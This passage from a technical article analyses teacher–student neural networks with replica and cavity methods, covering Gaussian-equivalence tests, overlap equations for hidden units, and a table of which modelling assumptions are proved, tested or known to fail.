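They also tested whether the teacher's output $\lambda_0$ and the student's output $\lambda_1$ are jointly Gaussian, since two quantities can each be Gaussian without being jointly so. They compared averages of $e^{t_0\lambda_0+t_1\lambda_1}$ with the prediction over a grid of values of $t_0$ and $t_1$ between 0 and 1, and found a mean relative error of 1.5%. The test covers one teacher–student pair at a time, and such moderate values of $t_0$ and $t_1$ do not test the extreme tails of the distribution.

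The hypothesis can fail when a few units dominate. If the readouts of 100 uncorrelated units fall off as $1/i$, the strongest unit produces 61% of the output's variance, so the output takes on that unit's non-Gaussian shape. Gaussian equivalence failed for the same reason with targets that depend on a single direction.

The calculation also assumes that each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit and that other overlaps are of order $1/\sqrt d$. Nguyen and Barbier prove the bound on the other overlaps when all readouts are equal, which makes the units interchangeable. If the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the squared overlaps of one student vector with all of them add up to at most one. Because the units are interchangeable, this total is divided equally among them, so each squared overlap is of order $1/d$. The argument fails when the readouts are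 unequal.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues conjecture that their formula for one hidden layer is exact when the activation has no quadratic part, and a partial proof for a special case supports this.

### The cavity argument

The leave-one-out argument of Nguyen and Barbier reaches the same formula without replicas. Physicists call this approach the cavity method, because in a magnet it removes one atom and asks how the rest would act on the empty place. In a network, it removes one hidden unit at a time:

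1. Split the label into the contribution of unit $i$, the contribution of all other units, and the noise.
2. For a student drawn from the posterior, write the other units' contribution as its posterior average plus a fluctuation. The average depends only on the data, so we can subtract it from the label.
3. Assume that the fluctuations are Gaussian and independent from example to example. They then act as extra label noise of variance $\varepsilon$, the student's squared error.
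4. What remains is a single-layer problem for one weight vector, with noise variance $(\Delta+\varepsilon)/r_i^2$, where $r_i$ is the readout weight. Its solution gives the overlap $q_i$.
5. The overlaps of all the units determine $\varepsilon$, which closes the equations.

For step 4, we can use the single-layer formula with a Gaussian prior. When each label is very noisy, the label term is proportional to $h(q)$. This is the correlation between the outputs of two units whose weight vectors have overlap $q$, after removing the linear part. Up to a constant and a factor of two, the free entropy becomes the expression that Nguyen and Barbier maximise to find each unit's overlap. The proved theorem doesn't quite cover this step, because it keeps $n/d$ fixed and here $n/d$ grows with $d$.

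If all the readouts are equal, both derivations give the same condition,

$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\frac{h'(q)}{\Delta+h(1)-h(q)}=\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $\alpha=n/d^2$ and $\gamma$ is the width divided by $d$. But the equations alone do not always determine the answer. For $\tanh(2z)$ units with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.1$, both $q=0$ and a specialised solution satisfy the cavity equations between roughly 3.3 and 3.9 examples per weight. The replica free entropy switches between them at 3.5. Nguyen and Barbier note that their equations can have several solutions and describe a way to choose among them, although they found only one in each of their experiments.

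The cavity argument also requires a weaker assumption than the Gaussian-output hypothesis. Only the student's remaining uncertainty has to be Gaussian, so the argument still holds with a dominant unit once the student has learned that unit well. This is why it covers steep readouts.

Agreement between the replica and cavity derivations is good evidence for the continuation in $s$, because the cavity derivation does not use it. The agreement is weaker evidence for concentration, which both derivations assume.

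### Where each assumption stands

| Assumption | Proved for | Tested for | Known to fail for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation to $s=0$ and exchange of limits | Not proved directly; interpolation gives the same formula for matched single-layer students | Linear regression, against random-matrix theory; networks with hidden units, by simulation | Binary perceptron between 1.245 and 1.448 examples per weight, if we continue only the solution that dominates at $s=1$ |
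| Overlaps concentrate | Matched single-layer students with slight side information; committee machines, given one unproved inequality | Networks about as wide as their input, by posterior sampling | Outputs that hide the teacher's sign, without side information; mismatched students that split into groups |
| Replica symmetry | Matched single-layer students; convex losses | Regression with a tree committee; a softmax attention head | Binary perceptron with more than 0.833 random labels per weight; tree-committee classification in its broken phase |
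| The stationary point with the largest free entropy is the right one | Matched single-layer students; quadratic networks with width different from $d$ | Wide networks, by sampling that starts at the teacher's weights, which checks the solution but not the choice | No clear failure; the general wide-network formula may choose wrongly for quadratic units narrower than $d$ |
| Outputs on a new input are jointly Gaussian | Quadratic networks, through the central limit theorem for their measurements | ReLU network with 300 inputs | Targets that depend on one direction; networks with one dominant unit |
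| Each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit | Small overlaps between different units, for equal readouts | Posterior sampling with ReLU and $\tanh(2z)$ units | Quadratic units, which rotations can mix freely |
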